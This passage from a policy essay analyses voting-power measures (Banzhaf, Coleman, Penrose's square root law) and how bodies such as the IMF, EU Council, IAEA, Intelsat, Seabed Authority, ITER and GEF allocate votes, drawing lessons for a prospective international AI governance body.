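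The Soviet Union also objected to the order of events. The United States would have kept its bombs until the system of control was working, while other states accepted inspection and gave up the chance to build their own. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, and that the veto over enforcement remain in the Council. The Soviet government also did not want foreign inspectors and managers in its closed economy. It had an alternative to an agreement because its own bomb programme was well under way and produced a successful test in August 1949. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Council resolution endorsing the Commission's majority proposals.

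Dropping the veto clause would probably not have saved the plan, since the other Soviet objections would have remained. Acheson thought the clause was pointless because punishing a great power for breaking the agreement would mean war under any voting rule. In his view, the real value of inspection was the warning it gave everyone else. The same reasoning applies to an AI body whose members include powerful compute hosts. It would gain more from inspections that no host could veto than from the power to vote for penalties that nobody could safely impose.

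## Why a share of votes is not a share of power

From 1958 to 1972, Luxembourg's vote in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, could never change the result of an ordinary majority decision. The three largest members had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal from the Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass. Luxembourg could make a difference only if the other five members cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

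Luxembourg looked overrepresented, since it had a quarter as many votes as Germany with about one two-hundredth of the population, as Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2004) point out in *Voting in the European Union*. But its single vote did not count under the actual threshold, though it would have with a threshold of 11 or 13. Luxembourg did have influence when a decision required unanimity, because it could veto it. Proposals that did not come from the Commission also needed the support of four members, so Luxembourg could be the fourth when the three largest states agreed.

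### The Banzhaf index

The Banzhaf index is the usual measure of voting power, meaning a member's chance of changing an outcome. Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and mathematician, devised it in 1946 while considering how to distribute votes in the UN. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, arrived at it independently in 1965.

With *n* members there are 2ⁿ possible ways to vote yes or no, and each produces a coalition of members in favour. A member is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. Each such case is called a swing. If member *i* has ηᵢ swings, there are two versions of the index:

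Absolute index: ψᵢ = ηᵢ / 2ⁿ⁻¹

Normalized index: βᵢ = ηᵢ / (η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₙ)

The absolute index is the probability that member *i* decides the result when every other member votes yes or no independently and with equal probability. The normalized index is member *i*'s share of all swings. Percentages of power below are normalized indices.

Suppose members A, B and C have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a decision needs 51. Three coalitions can win:

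| Winning coalition | Votes | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99 | A and B |
| A and C | 51 | A and C |
| A, B and C | 100 | A |

A has three swings, and B and C have one each, so A has 60 per cent of the power and the other two have 20 per cent each. B's 49 votes give it no more power than C's single vote, because either B or C can give A the majority it lacks. Together, B and C have only 50 votes, one too few to win without A.

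The same count for the six-member Council gives 14 winning coalitions out of 64. France, West Germany and Italy each had 10 swings, or 24 per cent of the power. Belgium and the Netherlands each had six, or 14 per cent, and Luxembourg had none.

Members can even gain votes and lose power. Życzkowski and Słomczyński imagine a parliament in which four parties have 42, 24, 20 and 14 seats. The second party breaks up, and its members join the others, which then have 54, 26 and 20 seats. The party that grew from 20 seats to 26 used to have a sixth of the power and now has none, because the largest party can pass anything alone. The reverse can happen in real organizations. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2026) cites a 1980 study of an IMF reform under which 38 countries would lose voting weight but gain power.

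The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis objected that voting power indices ignore what members want and therefore reveal nothing about how members behave. Leech (2002), in *Voting power in the governance of the International Monetary Fund*, replies that the indices are tools for designing institutions and are not meant to predict behaviour. This is a good defence when founders cannot know who will side with whom in twenty years' time, but it is weaker when some alliances are already obvious.

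### Power in the IMF

Votes in the IMF depend mostly on quotas. Petróczy calculated the Banzhaf index of all 191 members for every threshold from 50 to 87 per cent. The table gives the results for six members at the two thresholds the IMF uses most.

| Member | Power at 50% | Power at 85% | Voting weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.26% | 2.90% | 16.49% |
| Japan | 5.54% | 2.90% | 6.14% |
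| China | 5.49% | 2.90% | 6.08% |
| India | 2.43% | 2.73% | 2.63% |
| Brazil | 2.05% | 2.58% | 2.22% |
| Ethiopia | 0.08% | 0.15% | 0.09% |

On ordinary decisions, the United States has about 40 per cent more power than its voting weight suggests, and the other large members have slightly less than theirs suggest. When many members vote independently, their votes tend to divide fairly evenly, so a single block of 16.49 per cent is often large enough to decide the result, while smaller blocks seldom are.

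The size of this advantage depends heavily on the assumption that members vote independently. Petróczy gives the example of one member with 20 per cent of the votes and 200 small members that share the rest equally. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the large member has 97.74 per cent of the power on the Banzhaf index, because the small members' random votes almost cancel out. The Shapley–Shubik index, which counts the orders in which members could join a coalition, gives it only 24.88 per cent. Petróczy prefers the Banzhaf index for the IMF because Leech found that the Shapley–Shubik index underestimates the largest members' influence in bodies of this kind. Because the two results differ so much, the American figure of 23.26 per cent is less certain than its two decimal places suggest, especially as many small members of the IMF vote through a shared director and so do not vote independently.

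Power and weight match most closely at a threshold of 58 or 59 per cent, depending on the measure used. At 58 per cent the United States would have 16.93 per cent of the power, and no member's power would differ from its weight by more than about 3 per cent of that weight. Petróczy concludes that negotiators should pay as much attention to the threshold as to the weights, which are harder to change. But a higher threshold makes decisions harder to reach. About half of all possible coalitions win at 50 per cent, and only 26.16 per cent win at 58 per cent. Raising the threshold would also require an amendment to the Articles, which the United States could veto.

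### Blocking power and Coleman's measures

When decisions require an 85 per cent majority, the index gives the United States the same power as Japan, China and Germany, yet only the United States can block a decision alone. The index does not reflect this difference because it measures each member's share of the swings, not how few decisions can pass. Using the IMF's weights for 1999, Leech found that only about one coalition in 80,000 reached 85 per cent. Almost all of these needed every large member, so the large members had nearly the same number of swings.

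The American sociologist James Coleman proposed measures in 1971 that separate blocking a decision from bringing one about. If ω is the number of winning coalitions, they are:

- the power of the body to act: ω / 2ⁿ, the share of all coalitions that win
- a member's power to prevent action: ηᵢ / ω, the share of winning coalitions that would lose without it
- a member's power to initiate action: ηᵢ / (2ⁿ − ω), the share of losing coalitions that would win if it joined

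In the example with 50, 49 and 1 votes, three of the eight coalitions win, and all three need A. A's power to prevent action is therefore 3/3 = 1, while B and C each have 1/3. A's power to initiate action is only 3/5, because it needs a partner. Leech (2002) emphasizes in *The use of Coleman's power indices to inform the choice of voting* that a member with a veto has a power to prevent action of 1, but is not a dictator unless it can also pass decisions alone.

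Leech's results for the IMF in 1999, when the United States had 17.55 per cent of the votes and Japan 6.30 per cent, show the difference:

| Measure | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Power to prevent action at 50% | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| Power to prevent action at 85% | 1 | 0.998 |
| Power to initiate action at 50% | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| Power to initiate action at 85% | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

On Coleman's measure, a member has a veto only if it scores exactly 1, so America has one and Japan, at 0.998, does not. If every other member supported a proposal, it would pass over Japan's objection with 93.7 per cent of the votes, but fail over America's with 82.45 per cent, short of the required 85. Japan's score is so high because the calculation treats all coalitions as equally likely, and nearly all random coalitions that reach 85 per cent only just do so and would fall short without Japan. Real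 proposals that reach a vote usually have wide support, and Japan could seldom block one of those without allies. A score just below 1 can therefore greatly exaggerate a member's ability to block proposals.

Both countries' power to initiate action almost disappears at the 85 per cent threshold. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation in the negotiations that created the IMF, predicted this effect in 1943, when the Americans planned an 80 per cent threshold for major questions. He warned that it would limit American power to change existing arrangements as much as it increased American power to stop unwanted changes. Leech agrees and recommends simple majorities for all decisions, partly because, he argues, the United States would gain influence.

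The United States has nevertheless kept its veto, with good reason. A country that is content with the existing rules, or can pursue its aims outside the organization, loses little when decisions become harder to pass. In an AI body, compute hosts would probably also care more about stopping restrictions on themselves than about passing rules for others.

### Penrose's square root law

The Banzhaf index can also measure the power of citizens, whose governments vote on their behalf. Penrose asked how much power each country should have for every citizen to have the same chance of deciding the final result. He found that making a country's power proportional to its population gives citizens of large countries too much power. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (Życzkowski and Słomczyński, 2012) gives the derivation.

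Take a country with *N* voters, where *N* is an odd number equal to 2*j* + 1. One voter decides the national result only when the other 2*j* voters split evenly. If they vote yes or no at random, the probability of an even split is

*P* = (2*j*)! / (*j*!)² × (1/2)²ʲ

With three voters this is 1/2, and with five it is 3/8. For large numbers, Stirling's approximation for factorials, *n*! ≈ √(2π*n*) × (*n*/e)ⁿ, simplifies it to

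*P* ≈ 1/√(π*j*) ≈ √(2/(π*N*))

A voter in a country of one million would thus decide about one national vote in 1,250, and a voter in a country of 100 million about one in 12,500. The larger country has a hundred times as many people, but its voter's chance of deciding the vote is only ten times smaller.

The government then votes in the international body, where it has probability ψ of deciding the result. A citizen decides the final outcome only if both things happen, so the citizen's chance is ψ × √(2/(π*N*)). That chance is the same in every country only if ψ is proportional to √*N*, so a country's power should grow with the square root of its population. India has about 158,000 times Tuvalu's population, so under Penrose's law it should have about 400 times Tuvalu's power.

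An example from Życzkowski and Słomczyński shows the problem with proportional weights. A union has one state of 80 million people and eight states of 10 million each. If votes are proportional to population, the large state fails to get its way only when all eight small states oppose it, which produces a tie. If each small state is equally likely to vote either way, that happens on average once in 256 votes. Just over half of the large state's citizens can therefore decide nearly everything for a union of 160 million. With square root weights, the large state has √8, or about 2.8, times as many votes as each small one. It then loses whenever six or more of them oppose it, which happens about 14 per cent of the time.

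### The Jagiellonian Compromise

Penrose's law concerns power, and a country with a square root share of the votes may not have the same share of the power. Życzkowski and Słomczyński, who worked at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, proposed a solution for the EU in 2004. Each member would have votes in proportion to the square root of its population, and the threshold would be the one at which power matches weight most closely. For *M* members with populations *N*₁ to *N*ₘ, this threshold is approximately

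*q* = 1/2 × (1 + √(*N*₁ + … + *N*ₘ) / (√*N*₁ + … + √*N*ₘ))

For the EU's 27 members in 2010, the formula gives 61.6 per cent. The proposal became known as the Jagiellonian Compromise because it gave the largest states more power than the Treaty of Nice did but less than the double majority.

Populations change, so the two mathematicians also looked for a threshold that depended only on the number of members. In *From a toy model to the double square root voting system* (2007), they imagined a body in which one member had twice the weight of each of the others, and obtained 1/2 × (1 + 1/√*M*). Later they averaged over randomly generated populations. In such cases the square roots of the members' population shares add up to about √(π*M*)/2, which turns the longer formula into

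*q* ≈ 1/2 + 1/√(π*M*)

This gives a threshold of 60.9 per cent for 27 members and about 54 per cent for 193. The second figure is rougher, since the world's population is not a random draw. The threshold falls as membership grows because many independent members behave more predictably as a group. Weight and power therefore match fairly well at a threshold near one half.

Kirsch and Langner (2008), in *Invariably Suboptimal*, found that power under the compromise differed from Penrose's ideal by at most 0.14 per cent of any member's share. They also calculated that 16.4 per cent of possible coalitions could pass a decision under the compromise, compared with 12.8 per cent under the double majority and 2.0 per cent under the Nice rule.

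The Polish government put the proposal to the EU summit of June 2007 with the slogan "the square root or death". The other governments rejected it in favour of the double majority. Kirsch and Langner suspect that these governments did not want to change the rules completely at such a late stage. Germany and the smallest members also had reason to prefer the double majority, because they would have lost power under the Polish proposal.

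### How double majorities squeeze medium-sized states

Kirsch and colleagues calculated the power that the EU's 27 remaining members have under the double majority, and would have under the Jagiellonian Compromise:

| Member | Population (millions) | Power, double majority | Power, Jagiellonian Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 81.1 | 11.89% | 9.89% |
| Poland | 38.0 | 6.54% | 6.80% |
| Netherlands | 17.2 | 3.70% | 4.56% |
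| Sweden | 9.8 | 2.84% | 3.44% |
| Ireland | 4.6 | 2.22% | 2.37% |
| Malta | 0.4 | 1.71% | 0.72% |

The four largest members and the seven smallest have more power under the double majority, and the 16 in between have less. The population count benefits large states, and the count of states benefits small ones. Each member's power is roughly a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to its population. On a graph of power against population, this is a straight line, whereas Penrose's law is a curve that rises steeply at first and then flattens. The line crosses the curve twice, so it lies above the curve at both ends and below it in the middle.

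Penrose considered a double count of this kind in 1952 and remarked that it "would tend to favour large countries". Adjusting the thresholds does little to help. Kirsch and Langner found that the combination of thresholds closest to Penrose's ideal required 17 of 27 states with 77.5 per cent of the population. It still gave medium-sized states too little power, and only 2.2 per cent of coalitions could pass anything.

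Thresholds can also shift power in ways that nobody planned. When the United Kingdom left the EU, the eight smallest members lost power, although their shares of both the member states and the population rose. This happened because the requirement for 55 per cent of states is rounded up to a whole number, so it fell from 16 of 28 states to 15 of 27. That made the requirement easier to meet, and small states get most of their power from it. If the number had stayed at 16, Malta's power would have risen by 24 per cent instead of falling by 4 per cent.

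Sweden is treated unfairly here only if Penrose's law is the right standard of fairness, and the law depends on voters deciding independently.

### When citizens of a country think alike

Real voters are not independent. If they were, the average gap between the two sides in a national vote would be √(2*N*/π), or about 800 votes in a country of one million voters. National votes are rarely so close. People in the same country share news, parties and economic interests, which push many of them in the same direction.

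Życzkowski and Słomczyński accept that the law fails when opinions are strongly correlated. They still assume independence because correlations vary by issue and over time, which makes them hard to build into a permanent rule. This is a fair reason not to fit the weights to current opinion polls, but independence is still not a neutral assumption, because other assumptions lead to different weights.

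In 2007 Claus Beisbart and Luc Bovens compared two ideals, the greatest total benefit for all citizens and equal expected benefit for each. As Petróczy summarizes their results, square root weights best serve both ideals if interests within each country are unrelated. If everyone in a country has the same interests, the greatest total benefit requires weights in proportion to population, but equal expected benefit requires equal weights. The last result holds because when all citizens of a country win or lose together, each one's prospects depend on how often the country gets its way, so equal prospects require equal power for every country. One state, one vote can therefore be justified in terms of individuals, but only in this extreme case and only for those who care more about equal prospects than about the total.

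Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2012), in *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations*, kept Penrose's aim of equal influence but studied choices along a scale, such as how strict an emission standard should be. In their model, each government takes the position of its median voter, the voter with equal numbers of others on either side. The international body then adopts the weighted median of the governments' positions. A government is more likely to be decisive if it has more votes, or if its position tends to be close to the centre.

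If all voters are independent, large countries have an advantage beyond their voting weight. The median of a large group varies less than that of a small one, so a large country's position is usually nearer the centre, by a factor that grows with √*N*, where *N* is its population. Each citizen has a 1/*N* chance of being the country's median voter, so equal influence for all citizens requires a country's power to be proportional to *N*. Being nearer the centre already contributes a factor of √*N*, so voting weight needs to be proportional only to √*N*. But if national positions differ mainly because whole countries lean one way or the other, large countries are no more central than small ones, and weights should be proportional to population.

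Even small differences between countries can lead to the second case. If opinion in a country of ten million follows a bell curve, chance alone would move its median by only about 0.0004 of the typical spread between individuals. A national leaning of one hundredth of that spread would be 25 times as large. Petróczy reports that a later version of the study by Kurz and colleagues likewise found that realistic divisions between countries make proportional weights the right choice for equal influence again. The square root rule for equal influence therefore depends on an assumption that even slight national differences can violate.

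People in different countries can also hold similar opinions. According to *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* (2012), if the same strong influence acts on all voters in a union, it hardly matters how votes are distributed among their governments. Whichever governments have the most votes tend to want what most people in the union want.

These results depend on how much opinion varies within countries compared with between them, and no survey seems to have measured this for AI policy. The balance probably depends on the decision. If a proposal would limit frontier data centres, many citizens of a compute host would share the cost in lost investment and tax revenue, while people in other countries would bear little of it. Opinion would then differ between countries, and equal influence would require proportional weights. On how to stop people from using AI to design a pathogen,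 nearly everyone might want the same thing, and the weights would matter less. Rules on AI in schools or workplaces are the most likely to fit Penrose's assumption, because they divide parents, employers and workers within every country, but even there national differences in wealth or culture could easily be large enough to make the assumption fail.

The model of Kurz and colleagues also makes two assumptions that may not hold for AI. The first is that, before the issue is known, no country expects to be further from the centre than any other. Compute hosts might want looser rules year after year, and the weights would then determine which side regularly wins. The second is that governments vote as their median citizen would, which is doubtful for technical questions that few citizens follow and implausible for governments that hold no free elections. An AI body could still adopt square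 root weights as a compromise between counting states and counting people, but Penrose's law would be a poor argument for them.

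## How organizations for costly or dangerous technologies divide votes

Penrose's law bases a state's voting weight only on its population. When states set up an organization for an expensive or dangerous technology, they usually care more about who already has the technology, who uses it and who pays for it. The table shows how five organizations have turned these factors into votes, seats or vetoes. The last one finances environmental projects and is included more for its voting rule than for its subject.

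| Organization | Who gets votes | What passes a decision of substance | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (Board) | 35 members, one vote each, with 13 seats for the "most advanced" | A majority of votes cast; two thirds for the budget | No member alone |
| Intelsat, 1964–73 | Members, by expected use | On important decisions, US votes plus 12.5 per cent | The United States alone; Western Europe together, for a time |
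| International Seabed Authority (Council) | 36 members, one vote each, in interest groups | Two thirds of votes cast, unless most of any chamber objects | A third of the votes, or a majority of one chamber |
| ITER | Seven members, by contribution | Unanimity on major questions, otherwise a weighted vote | Any member, on major questions |
| Global Environment Facility | States equally, and donors by contribution | 60 per cent of participants and 60 per cent of contributions | More than 40 per cent of either |

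### Reserved seats on the IAEA Board

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. It began work in 1957, after the Baruch Plan had failed. Its statute affirms the sovereign equality of all member states and gives each member one vote in an annual General Conference. A 35-member Board of Governors runs the agency, and each governor also has one vote.

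States have unequal access to seats on the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Every year the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which includes producing raw materials such as uranium. If any of eight world regions has no state among the ten, the Board adds the most advanced member from that region. Designated states can return every year, but the other 22 members, which the General Conference elects by region, serve two-year terms and cannot win two of these terms in a row.

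For 2025–26 the Board designated Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Japan, the Netherlands, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States (IAEA, *Election of Members of the Board of Governors*, 2025). The 2022–23 list was the same except that it had Argentina and Switzerland instead of Brazil and the Netherlands (IAEA, *Election of Members to the Board of Governors*, 2022).

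The statute does not explain how to measure advancement. During the 1956 negotiations, Egypt argued that countries claiming superiority in atomic energy should have to prove it, as Mayhew (2026) recounts in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, a history of the Board. A working group in 1988 tried six ways of sharing out seats, including by population, nuclear power generation and budget contributions, and wrote of "the futility of adopting any single factor". In the 1990s a group of experts largely agreed on a list of criteria, but not on how much each should count. An advantage of this vagueness is that the Board can recognize a new nuclear power without recalculating anything. But the existing members judge which countries qualify, and they have little reason to designate others in their place.

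When China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984, the Board agreed to give it an extra designated seat "unanimously and even without any discussion". Developing countries had by then spent seven years asking for more elected seats. In 1999 the General Conference approved expanding the Board to 43 seats, but the change needs acceptance by two thirds of the members. By 2025 only 68 of the required 120 had accepted it, and the requirement rises as new states join. The change also depends on a list assigning every member to a region, and the list must receive 90 per cent of the votes cast. States have not agreed on one, partly because Arab governments would not accept Israel in the Middle East group before a regional peace.

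The proportion of IAEA members with a seat on the Board of Governors has fallen from 23 of 60 in 1957 to 35 of about 180. Twelve members belong to no regional group, so they cannot stand for election. Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, was in this position for three decades until the Far East group admitted it after the 2025 conference.

A Board majority can report a state to the UN Security Council over the objections of Russia and China. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted to report Iran for breaching its obligations on inspections, with 23 members in favour, 3 against and 8 abstaining (Murphy 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Since only 26 members voted for or against, 14 votes would have been enough. Russia, China and Niger opposed the resolution. Russia and China have designated seats on the Board, but these give them no veto.

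Russia and China do have a veto in the Security Council, which decides on sanctions. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes action there as unlikely for that reason. When the Board reported Iran to the Council in 2006, the permanent members agreed to act, and several rounds of sanctions followed. The Board's vote also could not get inspectors into the sites that Israel and the United States had bombed, where Iran was still refusing access. The Board could establish that Iran was in breach without Russian or Chinese consent, but it needed others to enforce anything. Its finding was roughly the warning that Acheson, in 1946, had hoped inspections would provide.

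The leading nuclear states have accepted a Board that can outvote them. The Soviet Union complained in 1961 that the West had an "automatic voting majority" on the Board, and in 1970 it lost a vote on the Board's composition by 54 to 9, but it stayed in the agency. The reserved seats are probably only part of the reason the nuclear states accept this arrangement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires full inspections only of states without nuclear weapons, so the five nuclear powers it recognizes mostly vote on how to inspect other countries. An AI body that mainly inspected compute hosts could not reassure those hosts in the same way, because they would be voting on their own inspections.

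Seats based on capability are also assigned without regard to conduct. In a statement to the Board in June, the EU (2026) called it unacceptable that Russia, a designated member, continued to violate another member's sovereignty, but acknowledged that the statute bases designation on nuclear technology. India's delegate had raised a broader objection during the 1956 negotiations, warning that a Board dominated by a few industrial countries would recreate "a colonial situation" in the atomic age.

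### Intelsat and votes by use

Intelsat owned and ran the first global network of communications satellites. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded it in 1964 under an interim agreement. Members received votes according to their expected use of the system, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. The estimate also included domestic calls over very long distances, which gave the United States more votes because of calls between the mainland and Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

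Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) puts the initial American share of Intelsat's votes at 60.1 per cent. New members could take up to 17 per cent of the votes, which would reduce each founder's share proportionally but was supposed to leave the United States with at least 50.5 per cent. A starting share of 61 per cent fits these figures better, because reducing it by 17 per cent leaves 50.6 per cent, while the same reduction from 60.1 per cent leaves only 49.9 per cent.

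With more than half of the votes, the United States could block any decision. To pass fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed partners with another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so at least one European member had to agree. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days on certain questions, including the budget, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent, and the United States could go ahead with those three countries and no European support.

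The quorum rule followed the same logic. Under the treaty text from FCDO (1966), Britain's foreign ministry, a meeting needed members whose combined votes exceeded the largest member's by at least 8.5. The other members together held about 39 per cent of the votes, so no meeting could take place without the United States. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but their technology was not good enough. They accepted American control in return for a promise to renegotiate, because everyone expected the American lead to shrink. Forethought argues that the United States made this trade knowingly. It wanted to control the early choices, such as the type of satellite, and cared less about later ones.

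The definitive agreement opened for signature in August 1971 and took effect in February 1973. It capped the American share at 40 per cent, however much the country used the system, and took management away from COMSAT, the American company that had run it. It also created an assembly with one vote per country. On the new Board of Governors, a substantive decision could pass with two thirds of the weighted votes, cast by at least four governors, or with the support of all but three governors, whatever their weight. With 40 per cent, the United States could still prevent a two-thirds majority, but it needed three other governors to block a proposal that nearly everyone else supported. The EU's four-state clause works similarly.

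Members also recalculated the shares regularly as traffic changed, so Intelsat avoided the IMF's problem of outdated quotas. The United States knew from the start that its share would fall. A state that expects its lead in AI to grow would have less reason to accept such terms.

The United States stayed in Intelsat even as its voting share fell. Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969 and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. Its members privatized it in 2001, after fibre-optic cables and regional systems had taken much of its business and the end of the Cold War had removed the main American political motive for supporting it.

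The rule did less to attract a rival, the Soviet Union. Most Soviet long-distance communication was domestic, so votes based on international use would have given the country little influence. In 1971 it launched its own system, Intersputnik. The United States had not tried hard to include the Soviet Union. American officials avoided negotiating through the UN, partly because they feared Soviet delay and partly because they expected developing countries to demand equal votes.

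### Interest groups in the Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea created it and declared the minerals there "the common heritage of mankind". The Convention's negotiators had worked by consensus for years because the industrial states insisted on it, but at the end the United States called for a vote and voted against the text. The Reagan administration objected to limits on production, compulsory transfers of mining technology and a review conference that could later change the mining rules without American consent. It also thought the industrial states would have too little influence in the Authority's 36-member Council.

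Other industrial states had similar doubts, and few joined. In 1994 governments adopted a second agreement that removed most of these provisions and changed how the Council votes. The Convention had already divided the seats among five groups:

- four large consumers or importers of the minerals in question
- four of the largest investors in seabed mining
- four major exporters of the same minerals from mines on land
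- six developing states with special interests, such as landlocked states, islands or states with large populations
- eighteen states chosen to balance the world's regions

The 1994 agreement turned these groups into voting chambers. Consumers, investors and exporters each form one, and the developing states from the last two groups form a fourth. If the Council cannot reach consensus, a substantive decision needs two thirds of the votes cast, and it fails if a majority in any chamber opposes it. Three of the four investors can therefore stop a decision that the other 33 members support. Forethought's overview of voting structures describes the rule as requiring a majority in favour in every chamber, which is slightly too strict, because a chamber that splits two against two does not block a decision.

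Applications to explore for minerals get more protection. Once the Authority's technical commission recommends an application, the Council can reject it only with a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in every chamber. Two of the four investors can therefore block a rejection by voting against it. The chambers make it hard for the Council to act, and if it doesn't act on a recommended application, the mining company can proceed.

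The arrangement covers both meanings of stake. Investors get a chamber because of what they contribute and control, and exporters of copper, nickel and other metals get one because seabed mining could lower the price of what they sell. Only this one of the five organizations gives states a group veto because a decision could harm them.

The 1994 agreement also addressed American concerns. It guaranteed a seat among the consumers to the state with the largest economy when the Convention came into force, which was the United States. It also required the Council and the Assembly to base financial decisions on the recommendations of a committee that includes the five largest contributors and decides substantive matters by consensus. If the United States had joined, it would have had a veto in that committee, but on other matters it would have needed two allies to block a decision in its chamber.

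These changes led most industrial countries to join. Germany joined in 1994, France and Japan in 1996, and Britain and Russia in 1997. President Clinton signed the agreement, but the United States can't join without the consent of two thirds of the Senate, which has never voted on it. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, just enough to defeat it.

Forethought tentatively suggests that the United States stayed out because votes were not weighted. That seems doubtful, because an American administration had accepted the voting rule, and later opponents mostly objected to paying royalties to an international body and losing sovereignty. The United States also had alternatives to membership. It has treated the Convention's navigation rules as customary law that it can rely on without joining, and a 1980 U.S. law allows it to license seabed mining itself. In April 2025 President Trump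 ordered officials to speed up these licences, and within days a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to mine in the Pacific without the Authority's approval.

Nauru, a microstate, has also had a considerable effect on the Authority. The country sponsors another subsidiary of the same firm, and in 2021 it invoked a clause in the 1994 agreement that gave the Council two years to complete its mining regulations. The Council missed the deadline. Nauru could force the subject onto the agenda, but the Council can adopt regulations only by consensus, so any single member could hold them up.

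### ITER

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. The EU, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the founding agreement in 2006. The EU pays five elevenths (about 45 per cent) of the construction cost, and the other six pay one eleventh each. Most of them contribute mainly by manufacturing parts at home.

The ITER Council weights votes by contribution, but many decisions require unanimity, according to Forethought's overview. These include the budget, changes in how members share costs, the appointment of the Director-General, the admission of new members and amendments. The Council decides other questions by weighted vote if members cannot reach consensus. The EU, as host, must also agree to any decision on safety and licensing at the site.

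If a simple majority of the weighted votes were enough, the EU could win with the support of any one of the other six members. With 45 per cent of the votes, it would have 84 per cent of the power on the Banzhaf index (62 of the 74 swings), while each of the others would have less than 3 per cent. Decisions about money require unanimity, which protects the six from being outvoted by the EU and a single partner, and protects the EU from having to pay for plans that the six might agree among themselves.

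Members originally hoped to begin experiments around 2016, but in 2024 the project's managers moved the start of research to 2034. Faulty components and the division of manufacturing among seven members caused much of the delay, so it is weak evidence against unanimity.

The United States left the project in the late 1990s, when Congress withdrew support for a much more expensive version of the reactor, and rejoined in 2003 after the partners had redesigned it. The 2006 agreement made leaving less attractive by barring withdrawal for the first ten years and requiring any member that leaves later to still pay its share of the construction cost. Russia has remained a member and continued to supply parts since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

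### Paired counts in the Global Environment Facility

The Global Environment Facility helps developing countries pay for environmental projects, including cleaner energy technology. It began in 1991 as a pilot programme of the World Bank, where donors had most of the votes. Developing countries wanted a fund with equal votes, as in the UN. The 1992 climate convention required the body handling its money to have "an equitable and balanced system of representation". Talks between donors and recipients over what that meant broke down in Cartagena in December 1993 but succeeded in Geneva the following March.

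The compromise was a Council of 32 members, with 16 representing developing countries, 14 developed countries and 2 the former communist countries of Europe and Central Asia. The Council looks for consensus first. If that fails, any member can ask for a formal vote. To pass, a proposal needs the support of 60 per cent of the participating states, and the states supporting it must have made 60 per cent of the contributions. Each Council member casts the votes of all the states it represents.

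With 186 participants, a proposal needs 112 of them, and 75 can block it. Developing countries can easily block a proposal together, but they cannot spend the donors' money without the donors' agreement. The United States pledged about a fifth of the roughly $2 billion that donors promised in 1994, so it could not block a decision alone. Unlike in the EU's double majority, the second count measures money.

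The second count uses cumulative contributions, so a donor keeps its weight for past payments even if it later gives less. This rewards early donors but means a large new donor gains influence slowly. For an AI body, a cumulative count would be a poor measure of frontier compute, because chips bought years ago lose much of their value.

Donors renewed the fund seven times between 1998 and 2022, which suggests that they found the rule tolerable. But the rule did not oblige them to pay, and in 2018 the United States halved its pledge without needing anyone's vote.

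### Why the leading states joined or stayed out

The United States had advanced technology in all four technical fields, but the voting power available to it did not predict whether it joined or stayed. It joined the IAEA, where its vote counts the same as any other on the Board, and stayed in Intelsat after losing its majority. It stayed out of the Seabed Authority despite a guaranteed seat and a veto over finance. Founders chose each voting rule with the leading states' likely reaction in mind, so these cases cannot isolate the rule's effect. They do make it doubtful that votes alone will persuade a leading state to join.

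What the state could achieve alone seems to have mattered more. In Intelsat, the United States could launch satellites without help, but it needed other countries to allow ground stations and wanted the prestige of a shared system. In ITER, members wanted to share costs of more than €20 billion, and each gets access to the knowledge the project produces. IAEA inspections make it harder for more states to acquire nuclear weapons, which benefits the states that already have them. The Seabed Authority mainly offered American companies legal certainty, and asked for royalties and outside control in return.

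These organizations could manage secrecy because members could keep their most sensitive technology separate. Armed forces built their own satellite systems outside Intelsat, and American export controls limited what the organization could learn from military designs. Fusion power is still too far from commercial use for most governments to guard it closely. The IAEA's statute forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets, and its inspectors can measure nuclear material without learning how to build a warhead. The sensitive parts of AI may be harder to separate because the same model can have commercial and military uses.

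Alliances also made some rules easier to accept. Intelsat's founders were the United States and countries friendly to it, so a European veto posed little danger to American security. ITER includes rivals, but gives each a veto over the major questions. The Seabed Authority had to satisfy nearly every kind of state, and its system of chambers satisfied most of them. An AI body that asked compute hosts to accept limits, without offering them something they could not get alone, would have the same difficulty satisfying its most important members.

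## Whether votes should follow states, people or stakes

A voting rule can persuade the leading states to join and still be unfair to the others. Philosophers and international lawyers disagree about whether a fair rule should count states, people or stakes. A state's "stake" can mean what it contributes or controls, such as money or frontier compute, or how much a decision affects its people. In the IMF, creditors claim votes because they contribute money, while borrowers claim them because the IMF's decisions affect their people's lives.

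### Consent and freedom from domination

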